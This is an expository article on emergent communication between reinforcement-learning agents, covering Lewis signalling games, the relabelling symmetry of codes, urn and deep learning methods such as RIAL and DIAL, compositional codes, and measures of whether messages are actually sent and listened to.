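# Emergent communication between learned agents and the grounding of their messages in shared experience

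## What is a message between learned agents, and what grounds it?

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning concerned with the signals that artificial agents develop among themselves while learning a joint task. An agent is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in information about an environment and chooses actions in it. Its policy gives each available action a probability based on everything the agent has taken in so far. Learning adjusts this policy, usually through reinforcement learning, in which the environment returns a number called the reward and the training procedure makes actions that led to high reward more probable. Agents in this field mostly share a single reward, so they succeed or fail together. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, call the communication emergent because the symbols have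 no meaning and no rules of use when training begins.

Communication is useful to such agents when each sees only part of the situation. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) use the example of two robots that must meet as quickly as possible on a grid. Each robot knows only its own coordinates. The true state of the environment is the pair of positions, so each robot's observation, meaning what it receives from the environment itself, is half of the state.

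A message is a symbol, a string or a vector of numbers that one agent sends to another. It can affect the task only through what the receiver does next. The sender's code is its mapping from situations to messages, and the receiver's code is its mapping from messages to responses. Each code can be consistent even if the receiver's responses don't suit the situations in which the sender sends those messages.

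### The formal setting

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions, and "decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own information. The model has these parts:

- a number n of agents, and a set S of states s that the environment can be in
- a set A of actions, from which every agent chooses one at each step; together the choices form the joint action **a**
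- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, **a**), which give the chance that the environment moves from state s to state s′ after the joint action
- a reward R(s, **a**) that the whole team shares
- a set Z of observations, and a function O(s, i) that gives agent i its observation oᵢ in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Each agent keeps a history τᵢ of its own observations and actions. Without communication, its policy is πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ), the probability of an action given that history. With communication, agent i also sends a message mᵢ from a set M of possible messages, and its policy becomes πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ, m₋ᵢ), where m₋ᵢ denotes the messages from all other agents. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) both use this notation. An agent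 also needs a rule for what to send, so Goldman and Zilberstein split each policy into a part that picks actions and a part that picks messages. In each round of their model, agents act, then observe, then send messages. The aim is to find a set of policies that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, J = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ].

Goldman and Zilberstein also show that if the agents' observations together reveal the whole state, and every message carries the same penalty, no language does better than sending the raw observations. The robots on the grid, for example, need only exchange coordinates. Goldman and Zilberstein state that this result assumes the agents already share a language. A robot that receives "3, 7" cannot work out a position from it unless it has learned what such tokens go with. Research on emergent communication starts with agents that have not yet learned this.

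### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis worked out the smallest case of the problem in his book *Convention* (1969). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts, Bertrand Russell had ridiculed the idea that words got their meanings by agreement, since "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" would have had no words to agree in. Lewis responded to this old difficulty by trying to explain conventions without any agreement, explicit or tacit.

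In one version of his game, a parcel is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. The sender sees where the parcel is and sends either A or B. The receiver sees only the message and opens one door. Both earn 1 if the parcel is there and 0 otherwise. The sender and receiver each have four possible codes, which makes sixteen pairs. The table gives the share of rounds in which each pair succeeds.

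| Sender's code | Receiver: A → left, B → right | Receiver: A → right, B → left | Receiver: always left | Receiver: always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left → A, right → B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| left → B, right → A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of sender and receiver strategies succeed every time. Lewis called such a pair a signalling system; "perfect code" is a plainer name. If the sender sends A in both states, the receiver can only guess, and will be right half the time. Freeborn (2025) calculates in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* that each message in a perfect code carries exactly one bit of information, because it raises the probability of one state from ½ to 1, and log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1.

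The zeros in the table come from pairs in which both codes are one-to-one. The sender's A still always goes with the left door, so it carries a full bit, but the receiver opens the wrong door every time. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) distinguish two kinds of content. Informational content consists of the probabilities of the states given the message, and it depends only on how common the states are and on the sender's rule. Functional content also depends on the receiver. It consists of the states in which the receiver's response to the message succeeds and so helps maintain both agents' rules. Messages in the pairs that always fail therefore have full informational content but no functional content.

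A pair of codes is in equilibrium when neither agent could raise the reward by changing its own code alone. Both perfect codes are strict equilibria, since any one-sided change lowers the reward. Four other pairs in the table are also in equilibrium, those in which the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the message. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, calls these pooling equilibria. The sender can't gain by changing its code because the receiver ignores the message, and the receiver can't gain by using the message because it is always the same. If the parcel lies behind the left door nine times in ten, a receiver that always opens the left door succeeds that often without any communication.

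With three states, communication can also partly succeed. Suppose the sender uses one message for state 1 and a second message for both state 2 and state 3. The receiver does the right act for state 1 on the first message, and the right act for state 3 on any other message. If the states are equally probable, these strategies succeed in two rounds out of three. Neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, even though a third message is unused, so learning can stall there.

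Lewis assumed rational players with common knowledge of the game. Skyrms later replaced rational choice with evolution or simple learning, which brings the model close to learned agents. Much current work uses an enlarged version called a referential game. In the version Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the sender receives two photographs, drawn from about 500 categories of object, with one of them marked. It sends a single symbol to the receiver, which sees the same photographs in random order. Both networks earn reward if the receiver picks the marked one.

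### The relabelling symmetry

With N states, N messages and N acts, a perfect code needs a different message for every state. The sender can choose from N messages for the first state, N − 1 for the second, and so on down to 1, and these choices determine the receiver's code. There are therefore N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes, which is two for two states, six for three, and 3,628,800 for ten. All earn the same reward.

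The reason is general. Write σ(m | s) for the probability that the sender sends message m in state s, and ρ(a | m) for the probability that the receiver responds to m with act a. Let φ be any permutation of the messages, such as the swap of A and B. Now let the sender send φ(m) wherever it used to send m, and let the receiver respond to φ(m) as it used to respond to m. Before the change, the probability that act a follows state s was

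Σₘ σ(m | s) ρ(a | m),

and the change merely reorders the terms of this sum. Every act follows every state as often as before. Since the reward depends only on states and acts, it stays the same.

This relabelling symmetry holds for poor codes as well as perfect ones. When messages are vectors of numbers, even more codes are equivalent, because any transformation the receiver can undo can replace the permutation. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines symmetry for a whole Dec-POMDP as a one-to-one relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the transition probabilities, rewards and observation probabilities unchanged.

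So nothing in the reward selects one code. The code a pair of agents ends up with depends on accidents of training, such as the random numbers the networks start with. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) attributes to Skyrms the view that meaning arises when the agents settle on one of several signalling systems. The result is a convention, like driving on the right, because another choice would have worked equally well if everyone had made it. Agents built on large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing, instead start with words whose uses people settled long ago.

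### Cheap talk

The symmetry depends on messages carrying no penalty and changing nothing by themselves. Economists call such communication cheap talk. In the classic model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, a sender and a receiver may have different interests. Full disclosure is not an equilibrium when their interests differ, but "babbling", in which messages carry no information, always is. Agents with a shared reward gain nothing by misleading each other, so full disclosure can be an equilibrium for them. Babbling remains possible, and the pooling pairs in Lewis's game are examples of it. Cheap talk can still be valuable, as in the game of the two doors, where it doubles the rate of success.

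A penalty on messages can break the symmetry, but only if some states are more common than others. Suppose sending B reduces the reward by 0.1 and sending A has no penalty. When both doors are equally likely, each perfect code sends B in half the rounds and loses 0.05 per round on average, so the tie remains. When the parcel is behind the left door in eight rounds out of ten, the code that uses B for the right door loses only 0.02 per round on average, while the other loses 0.08. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) uses a game built on this principle. A robot signals by moving, longer movements use more energy, and some of the things it has to convey come up far more often than others. Its movements are not messages in the strict sense, because they affect the reward directly.

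### Self-play and cross-play

Because of the relabelling symmetry, it matters which partner an agent is tested with. Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with, while cross-play tests them with partners from a separate training run.

If many pairs each learn a perfect code for N equally probable states, with all N! codes equally likely, every pair scores 1 in self-play. In cross-play, a sender from one run and a receiver from another agree about any given state with probability 1/N, so their average score is 1/N, the same as the receiver could achieve by guessing without a message. Individual mixed pairs can score far from this average. With two states, half of them always succeed and the other half always fail.

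Hu and colleagues measured a gap of this sort in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own, and give each other hints. Agents from one training method averaged 23.97 points out of a possible 25 in self-play. When the experimenters paired them with agents from other runs of the same method, some with a slightly different network, the average fell to 2.52. Hints in Hanabi are not pure cheap talk, since each one uses up a limited resource and the rules give it a literal meaning, so a hint of "blue" points out the blue cards. The agents had built private conventions on top of that meaning, and these differed from run to run.

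### Three senses of grounding

A shared reward encourages agents to develop a dependable link between messages and states but does not determine which one. Researchers usually call such a link grounding, and they use the term in three ways.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. A system that defines its symbols only through other symbols is like a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Harnad proposed tying some basic symbols to perception, so that a system with a symbol for horses can pick out horses from its sensory input. Symbol grounding in this sense relates a single system to the world and doesn't require another agent.

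For the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, grounding is something people do together in conversation. A speaker presents an utterance, and the contribution is complete only when both parties believe that the listener has understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. An "uh-huh", a fitting reply or continued attention can serve as evidence of understanding. In this way the two build common ground, which is what both know and know that they both know. Lewis's game does not allow conversational grounding, because the receiver cannot answer and the sender learns only whether the round succeeded.

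In the remaining sense, a message is grounded if it is reliably linked to the things or events it is about, through experience available to both sender and receiver. Clark's example of common ground fits this sense well. After a day at the beach, he and his son can agree on a shade of pink for a room by mentioning a shell they both saw there. "Grounding" without a qualifier is best kept for this sense.

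A message can have symbol grounding without being grounded in shared experience. For example, one robot in a workshop has a thermal camera and sends K whenever the surface ahead is hotter than 60 °C. A second robot has an ordinary camera, and nothing it observes varies with heat. During training, both earned a reward whenever the second robot made a detour on receiving K. K meets Harnad's requirement for symbol grounding because the sender can pick out hot surfaces with its own sensor, without a human to interpret the symbol. But the receiver has only learned to associate K with rewarded detours, and its history would have been the same if K had signaled wet paint or a hole in the floor. The pair will do well as long as a detour is the right response. If the second robot later has to find a warm place to dry a cloth, K would carry the information it needs, but the robot has no experience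 of warmth to connect with K. Both robots could gain the missing shared experience if they had temperature sensors and passed the same hot surfaces during training while K was sent.

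## How do agents develop signals that mean nothing at first?

A shared reward does not determine which code agents use, so agents that start without a code have to reach one by trial and error. In the game of the two doors, they can do this with very simple learning rules.

### Learning with urns

Suppose the sender has one urn for each state and the receiver has one urn for each message. Each of the sender's urns starts with one ball marked A and one marked B, and each of the receiver's starts with one marked "left" and one marked "right". The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the message on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that message and opens the door it names. Both then put their balls back. If the parcel is behind that door, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it drew from. If not, they add nothing.

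This is Roth–Erev reinforcement, which takes its name from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. The probability of an option is proportional to the reward it has earned so far. If Rₜ(m | s) is the number of balls for message m in the urn for state s at round t, the sender's code is

σₜ(m | s) = Rₜ(m | s) ÷ Σₘ′ Rₜ(m′ | s),

and the receiver's code has the same form.

Suppose the parcel is on the right in round one, the sender draws A and the receiver draws "right". Each adds another ball of the kind it drew. The sender's probability of using A for the right door rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the receiver's probability of opening the right door on A. If the parcel is on the right again in round two, the pair's probability of success is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 0.61. If it is on the left, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 0.42, because A now tends to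 lead the receiver to the wrong door. The average probability of success has barely risen, from 0.5 to about 0.51. However, a success on the left is now more likely to come through B (probability 1/4) than through A (1/6).

Suppose that in round two the parcel is on the left, the sender draws B and the receiver opens the left door. The pair now has a 5/9 chance of success whichever door the parcel is behind. In round three the parcel is on the right, but the sender draws B and the receiver opens the left door, so no urn changes. The next time the parcel is on the right, the pair has a 4/9 chance of succeeding through A and only a 1/9 chance through B. Further successes will therefore mostly strengthen the code that the pair has begun to use.

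Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, proved that with two equally likely states the urns reach a perfect code with probability 1. Each of the two perfect codes has a probability of 1/2. The proof follows the proportions of the four kinds of ball in the sender's urns, x(left, A), x(left, B), x(right, A) and x(right, B). On average, these proportions move in a way that rules out endless cycles. They can come to rest only at a perfect code or where

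Q = x(left, A) · x(right, B) − x(left, B) · x(right, A)

equals zero. When Q is zero, the sender uses A and B in the same proportions for both doors, so its messages carry no information. Argiento and colleagues showed that once Q differs from zero, it moves further away from zero on average. Even a slight link between doors and messages therefore tends to grow, and the urns have no chance of settling on an uninformative code.

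### Partly informative codes

This guarantee does not extend to larger games. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) simulated the urns for a million rounds per run and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 0.8. The failure rate was 9.6% with three states and three messages, 21.9% with four states, and 59.4% with eight. Longer training helped little, since 19 of 100 runs with four states still failed after a hundred million rounds. However, every run did better than chance, so the agents always learned to communicate something.

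One of the failed runs with three states ended much like the partly successful three-state code described earlier, except that no message was left unused. In state 1, the sender used one message 56% of the time and another 44% of the time, and the receiver responded to both with the right act. The sender used its remaining message for both state 2 and state 3, so the receiver could only guess between them. Reserving one of the two synonyms for state 3 would have raised the reward, but only if both agents had made the change together.

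Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that such outcomes are a general feature of the urns. The urns can settle on any code in which every state has a message, every message is used, and a state with several messages shares none of them with another state. Perfect codes qualify, but so do codes that combine synonyms with ambiguous messages. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, found similar traps in a model of evolution in large populations. Since every message already has a use, a mutant with a better code has no free message to exploit.

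Agents have more trouble developing a code when the states are not equally likely. When one state had a probability of 0.8 and the other two had 0.1 each, none of Barrett's 100 runs reached a perfect code, and 37 approached a success rate of 0.8, which a receiver can reach without any communication.

Some changes to the learning rule help. Adding one message reduced the failure rate with three states from 12% to 1.5% in a batch of 200 runs, although the resulting codes contained synonyms. Removing a ball after each failure raised the share of successful runs with four states from 78.1% to 99.2%, because the agents could unlearn a poor habit, but removing two balls lowered it to 76.0%. *The role of forgetting in the evolution and learning of language* reports a similar benefit from three learning rules that let agents forget old experience, because past partial success then influences their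 choices less.

### RIAL: messages as actions

Urns need a separate count for every state, which is impractical when an observation is an image or a long history. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) used neural networks instead and compared two ways of training them. Both build on Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward, Q, that the agent can expect from making each available choice now.

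In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), a message is simply another action:

1. The agent's network receives its observation, the messages that other agents sent at the previous step, its own last action and message, and a memory of earlier steps.
2. The network outputs one Q-value for every action and one for every message.
3. The agent picks the action with the highest value and, separately, the message with the highest value. With a probability of 0.05 it makes a random choice instead, so that it keeps exploring.
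4. Training reduces the squared error (y − Q)² for the choice it made. The target is y = r + γ max Q′, where r is the reward and max Q′ is the highest value among the choices at the next step.

The sender learns about a message only from the rewards that follow it. Foerster and colleagues had to switch off experience replay, a standard technique that trains a network on stored episodes. Both agents keep changing, so old episodes soon misrepresent how the partner behaves.

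### DIAL: gradients through the channel

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the agents' networks during training. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each weight in a network would change the error, and DIAL passes gradients from the receiver back to the sender:

1. The sender's network outputs Q-values for its actions and a real number m as its message.
2. The channel adds random noise with standard deviation σ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, so the receiver gets m̂ = Logistic(N(m, σ)).
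3. The receiver uses m̂ as an input when it estimates its own Q-values. Training then computes its error ΔQ, the difference between the target y and the estimate.
4. The chain rule carries this error back to the sender's weights θ:

   ∂(ΔQ)²/∂θ = ∂(ΔQ)²/∂m̂ × ∂m̂/∂m × ∂m/∂θ.

5. After training, the connection disappears. The sender transmits a single bit, which is 1 if m > 0 and 0 otherwise.

The formula covers the message's effect on the next step. In longer tasks, further terms account for its effect on later messages and rewards. A RIAL sender learns only from the reward that follows its chosen message, whereas a DIAL sender also learns from how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error.

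The noise makes it possible to replace real numbers with bits. With σ = 2, noise pushes an output of 0.5 below zero about 40% of the time, so the receiver can hardly distinguish it from −0.5. An output of 6 falls below zero only about once in 740 times. A sender that needs to convey a distinction therefore learns to produce values far from zero, and keeping only the sign then loses little information. In the experiments, outputs formed two separate clusters with noise and stayed near the middle without it. Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for successful training.

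### The switch riddle and the digit games

The first test was based on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes one prisoner at random to a room with a light switch, which is the prisoners' only way to communicate. On any visit, a prisoner may announce that everyone has been in the room. They all go free if this is true and die if it is false. In the experiment, a correct announcement earned a reward of 1 and a false one earned −1, and the switch was a one-bit message. With four prisoners, an episode lasted up to ten days, and each agent had 4^88,572 possible policies.

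With three prisoners, DIAL and RIAL both learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. DIAL learned fastest when the agents shared one set of network weights. In its solution, a prisoner who entered the room after the second day could tell from the switch whether one or two different prisoners had already been there. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights again did best, while RIAL agents with separate weights did no better than agents that could not communicate.

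The other tests used pictures of handwritten digits. In one game, two agents each saw a digit and exchanged one bit per step for five steps, four of which they could use before guessing each other's digit. DIAL agents with shared weights learned a binary code for the ten digits and reached the optimal result. RIAL failed to learn the game. In another game, each agent saw a coloured digit and could send one bit, giving either the digit's colour or its parity (odd or even). Sending the parity earned more reward. DIAL did far better here too, and RIAL's results fluctuated around poor solutions.

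These were early results on small tasks. Later systems added ways of pooling the agents' internal states or choosing whom to address, and *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still describes training with gradients between agents as widely used. The method requires access to the receiver's network during training. This access is easy to arrange in a simulator, but it also means the two agents learn much as a single network would.

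### Why independent agents leave the channel unused

Agents that learn separately face a joint exploration problem: as in a pooling equilibrium, neither gains by using the channel until the other does.

Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified game. The sender sees a random bit s₁. The receiver sees another random bit s₂ and chooses an action a, which is 1 or 2. The reward, (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a), is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd. As long as the receiver ignores the message, every action and every message earns 0 on average. A RIAL sender that predicts 0 therefore has an average error of zero and learns nothing. In DIAL, the gradient multiplies the receiver's error by a factor that depends on the receiver's observation and action, so the positive and negative terms no longer cancel and the sender learns which way to change its message.

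In the urns with two equally likely doors, chance eventually makes messages slightly informative, and both agents then build on them. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains why this often fails elsewhere. If the task has a single best policy without communication, the receiver should ignore any sender whose messages are still close to random.

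Suppose the parcel is behind the left door nine times in ten. The sender has begun to favour B for the right door, and sends it in 60% of those rounds and in 40% of the others. When the receiver gets B, the probability that the parcel is on the right is

0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 1/7.

The receiver still does best by opening the left door. Using the message improves its success rate only once the sender is more than nine times as likely to send B for the right door as for the left, and until then the sender gets no extra reward for being informative. If the doors were equally likely, the same 60–40 tendency would raise the success rate from 50% to 60%. Training often also rewards random behaviour to encourage exploration, which keeps pushing the sender's messages back towards noise.

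### Two losses that get communication started

Eccles and colleagues added a term to each agent's training objective, so that either agent could start using the channel before the other did. Their work builds on positive signalling, where the sender's messages depend on its experience, and positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

The term for positive signalling uses entropy, H, which measures how unpredictable a message is. A sender's messages carry most information about its history x when they vary a lot overall but are predictable given x. This suggests maximising the mutual information H(m) − H(m | x), but doing so directly led to poor solutions. The loss that Eccles and colleagues minimised instead is

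L(signalling) = −E[λ H(m) − (H(m | x) − H*)²],

where E is the average over histories and λ is a weight. The first term encourages a varied use of messages. The second keeps their unpredictability in a given situation near a target H*, usually about half the maximum, so the sender retains some randomness and can still change its code.

The loss for positive listening is

L(listening) = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|.

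Here π(a | x) is the probability that the receiver takes action a given its full history, and x′ is the same history without the messages. To estimate π̄, Eccles and colleagues ran the receiver's network with zeros in place of messages and trained it to predict the receiver's usual behaviour. The loss falls as messages make a larger difference to the receiver's actions.

The two losses get the agents to use the channel, but they don't favour useful communication. A sender can satisfy the first loss by reporting irrelevant details, and most ways of reacting to messages make the receiver worse at the task. Ordinary reward then has to shape the code.

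Eccles and colleagues tested this in two tasks. In the first, a sender and a receiver each saw a handwritten digit, and the receiver had to give the sum of the two. In the second, Treasure Hunt, treasure lay at the end of one of four tunnels. One agent could find it but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search for it. They trained 50 pairs in each condition and counted the runs that scored clearly higher than agents did without communication.

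| Added losses | Successful runs, digit sums | Successful runs, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Positive listening | 88% | 64% |
| Positive signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The order of events in the digit task supports the explanation. With the signalling loss, the reward the receiver could gain by using the channel rose before the reward the sender could gain. The listening loss reversed this order. An alternative that rewarded the sender for influencing the receiver never worked in the digit task. A sender can influence a receiver with messages that are unrelated to its digit.

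The losses did not eliminate partly informative codes. In a typical Treasure Hunt run with both losses, the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. If it was not there, the partner had to search the other three. As with the urns, the agents found a code that worked better than silence but then failed to improve it.

### Which pressures produce structured codes?

So far, each message has stood for a whole situation. Human languages are compositional: the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Someone who understands "red square" and "blue circle" can also understand "red circle".

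A shared reward does little to produce structured codes. Suppose agents must identify objects in ten colours and ten shapes, using messages of two symbols from an alphabet of ten. There are 100 objects and 100 possible messages, so there are 100! perfect codes, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. Only 2 × (10!)² of these, or about 2.6 × 10¹³, are compositional codes of the simplest kind, in which one position gives the colour and the other gives the shape. All perfect codes earn the same reward, because exchanging whole messages, like exchanging single symbols, doesn't affect success if both agents make the same exchange. If agents regularly end up with structured codes, something other than the reward must favour them.

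In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) reviewed about ten years of research on what might lead agents to develop such languages. They conclude that the agents' vocabulary must be smaller than the number of things they have to convey. Otherwise they can give each thing its own symbol and never need to combine symbols. This condition is not sufficient, because the example of colours and shapes meets it and nearly all perfect codes there still lack structure.

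Bailey and colleagues also find that regularising receivers (constraining how they learn) encourages compositional codes, as does periodically resetting the receivers to an untrained state. They suggest that resetting may have this effect because a sender loses less reward after each reset if its code is quick to learn.

The evidence is limited. Most experiments use small networks and simple settings, often with inputs that already list an object's properties separately. With these inputs, a sender doesn't have to discover that colour and shape are different things, as it would with a photograph. Researchers have also done little to compare types of network, including the Transformer, which underlies current language models. Language models can't show why structure would arise from nothing, because they learn from text that is already compositional.

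These studies mostly concern the sender's code, but Freeborn (2025) examined whether the receiver uses that code's structure. His main example has four states: a professor wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender's message distinguishes dresses from suits, and another's distinguishes red from blue. The receiver gets both messages and must pick the right outfit.

The standard receiver has an urn for each pair of messages. It can learn to pick the right outfit every time, but it learns nothing about "dress" by itself. If the second sender replaces its message for red with a new one, the receiver has to start a new urn for the pair of "dress" and the new message, with one ball for each of the four outfits. Its chance of success is then 1/4, even though "dress" already rules out both suits.

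Freeborn built two receivers that avoid this. The minimalist receiver learns separately from each single message, much like a simple neural network. After training, it can still use "dress" to narrow the choice to two outfits when the other message is unfamiliar, which raises its chance of guessing correctly to 1/2. The generalist receiver learns from all the available information, in effect the full joint probability distribution, so it can also work out what each message indicates alone. Both models developed compositional understanding. The game is very small, and some philosophers regard adding one property to another as a trivial form of compositionality. Still, the comparison shows that a receiver can treat every combination of messages as a separate signal even when the sender's code has a clear structure.

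### Does structure help a new listener?

Compositional structure does not help a receiver that has no experience of the code. In cross-play between pairs that have each learned a compositional code for the 100 objects, the average score is still no better than guessing. The receiver may interpret one position as the colour and the other as the shape, but it has not learned which symbol the new sender uses for red.

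If the newcomer can learn from examples that show an object together with its message, and it knows that each position stands for one property, it can work out the whole code from ten examples that cover every colour and every shape once, plus one that combines a colour and a shape from two of those ten. With an arbitrary one-to-one code, it would need 99 examples.

This advantage depends on how the newcomer learns. A receiver with an urn for every pair of symbols would still need experience of all 100 messages, however regular the code was. People seem to exploit such regularities. Freeborn cites 2008 experiments by Kirby, Cornish and Smith in which participants used the parts of signals to infer the meanings of new combinations. For artificial agents, the benefit from resetting receivers is indirect evidence that structured codes are easier to learn. A direct test would give untrained receivers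 structured and unstructured codes that worked equally well for the original pairs, and compare how many examples they needed to learn each.

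## How can one tell whether a message is used and what it means?

A code can have a clear structure and still have no effect, because the receiver may ignore it. The usual evidence that agents communicate is a rise in reward when experimenters add a channel. In a referential game this is enough, since the receiver has no other way to find out which picture is marked. The evidence is weaker when agents also act on their environment, because agents trained by one method may earn more reward than agents trained by another either by sending better messages or by acting better. A rise in reward also does not show what the messages are about.

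### Signalling and listening

The formal definitions of positive signalling and positive listening come from Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Let m̄, ō and ā be the sequences of messages, observations and actions of one agent over an episode. The agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on either of the other two, so that

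p(m̄, ō) ≠ p(m̄) p(ō) or p(m̄, ā) ≠ p(m̄) p(ā).

An agent shows positive listening if there is at least one message m from another agent for which

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0.

Here π(o, 0) is the agent's policy when a vector of zeros replaces the message, and the bars stand for a distance between the resulting courses of action. Almost any pair of trained networks will meet both conditions slightly, so the useful question is how strongly they do.

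For signalling, a common measure is speaker consistency (SC), the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) p(m))].

The probabilities come from counting how often each message and action occur together over many episodes. SC is zero if the message gives no information about what the sender will do.

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC), which requires an intervention. The experimenter sets up a test game, holds both agents' observations fixed, and feeds the receiver every possible message in turn. Within that game,

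p(a, m) = π_R(a | o_R, m) × π_S(m | o_S),

where π_R is the receiver's policy for actions and π_S is the sender's policy for messages. CIC applies the same mutual information formula to these probabilities, game by game, and averages the results. In this case a is the receiver's action.

A small example separates the two measures. A fair coin lands where both agents can see it. On heads the sender goes left and sends A, and on tails it goes right and sends B. The receiver also goes left on heads and right on tails, whatever message arrives. Each of the two combinations of message and sender's action has probability ½, so

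SC = ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

If we fix the coin at heads and change the message, the receiver goes left after both A and B. So p(a, m) = p(a) p(m), every logarithm is zero, and CIC = 0 bits.

This sender never sends B on heads, so B has a weight of zero in the formula, and CIC would be 0 even for a receiver that obeyed every message. Giving A and B equal weight in the intervention solves this. The receiver in the example still scores 0, while one that obeys every message scores 1 bit.

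The example also shows that a correlation between the sender's messages and the receiver's actions is not enough to establish listening. The correlation is a full bit here because both agents react to the same coin. Lowe and colleagues call this measure instantaneous coordination and count a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening, but agents that share an observation can produce a positive value without any listening. Lowe and colleagues also show that the measure can miss real listening. If the best reply to a message depends on the payoffs of the current round, a receiver may use every message and still take each action equally often after each message.

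Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. This measure has the same weakness, because the classifier's input was a weighted sum of messages whose weights depended partly on the receiver's own observation. The classifier could therefore predict some actions without any influence from other agents. Another of their experiments, in which four predators had to catch prey together, gives better evidence. The reward was highest when the trained agent chose its own messages, slightly lower when a person chose them using a chart of past observations and messages, and lower still when they were random.

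### Messages that predict actions and change nothing

Lowe and colleagues found signalling with almost no listening in a set of simple games. Two agents each chose one of two, four or eight actions. Each had its own payoff table, which gave its reward for every combination of actions, so their interests overlapped only in part. Both could see both tables. In every round, one agent, picked at random, sent a message, the other saw it and replied, and then both acted at the same time. There were 4, 6 or 10 possible messages, depending on the size of the game.

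When the payoffs stayed the same throughout training, agents settled on fixed actions or cycled through them, and SC was close to zero. When Lowe and colleagues instead drew new payoffs for every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, the messages did predict the sender's action. SC reached 0.187, 0.476 and 0.541 in the three sizes of game, compared with 0.001, 0.008 and 0.016 for random messages. Plots of the policies also seemed to show one agent announcing its next move.

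The interventions gave a different result. In 89.3% of the smallest games, 97.9% of the middle-sized ones and 99.9% of the largest, CIC was within 2% of its minimum, the value for a message that has no effect. (The formula puts this minimum at 0, but the published values start at 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, which are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10. The calculation behind them must have differed from the printed one, so only the distance from the minimum is informative.)

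Lowe and colleagues also trained agents under altered conditions and measured SC again.

| Training condition | SC, 2 actions | SC, 4 actions | SC, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random message replaces the real one before it arrives | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

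In the second condition, no message could reach the other agent during or after training. SC and the reward hardly changed. The reward averaged 1.42 in the smallest games, compared with 1.43 under ordinary training, so something other than higher reward had led the agents to signal.

The last two conditions suggest that the effect came mostly from layers shared between actions and messages. In the standard design, one network computed both, with separate outputs on top of the shared layers. For the network to choose good actions, its last shared layer had to separate situations that called for different actions. The message output used the same layer, so even with random weights it tended to produce different messages before different actions. Using separate networks for actions and messages removed most of the effect.

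The receivers did not use this information because the payoff tables already contained it. Lowe and colleagues trained further networks to predict the opponent's action, and their accuracy was about the same with and without the opponent's message. The same pattern appeared in repeated games where agents remembered the last five rounds. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this pattern is common, but shared layers are common, and wherever agents have them, a correlation between messages and actions is poor evidence of communication.

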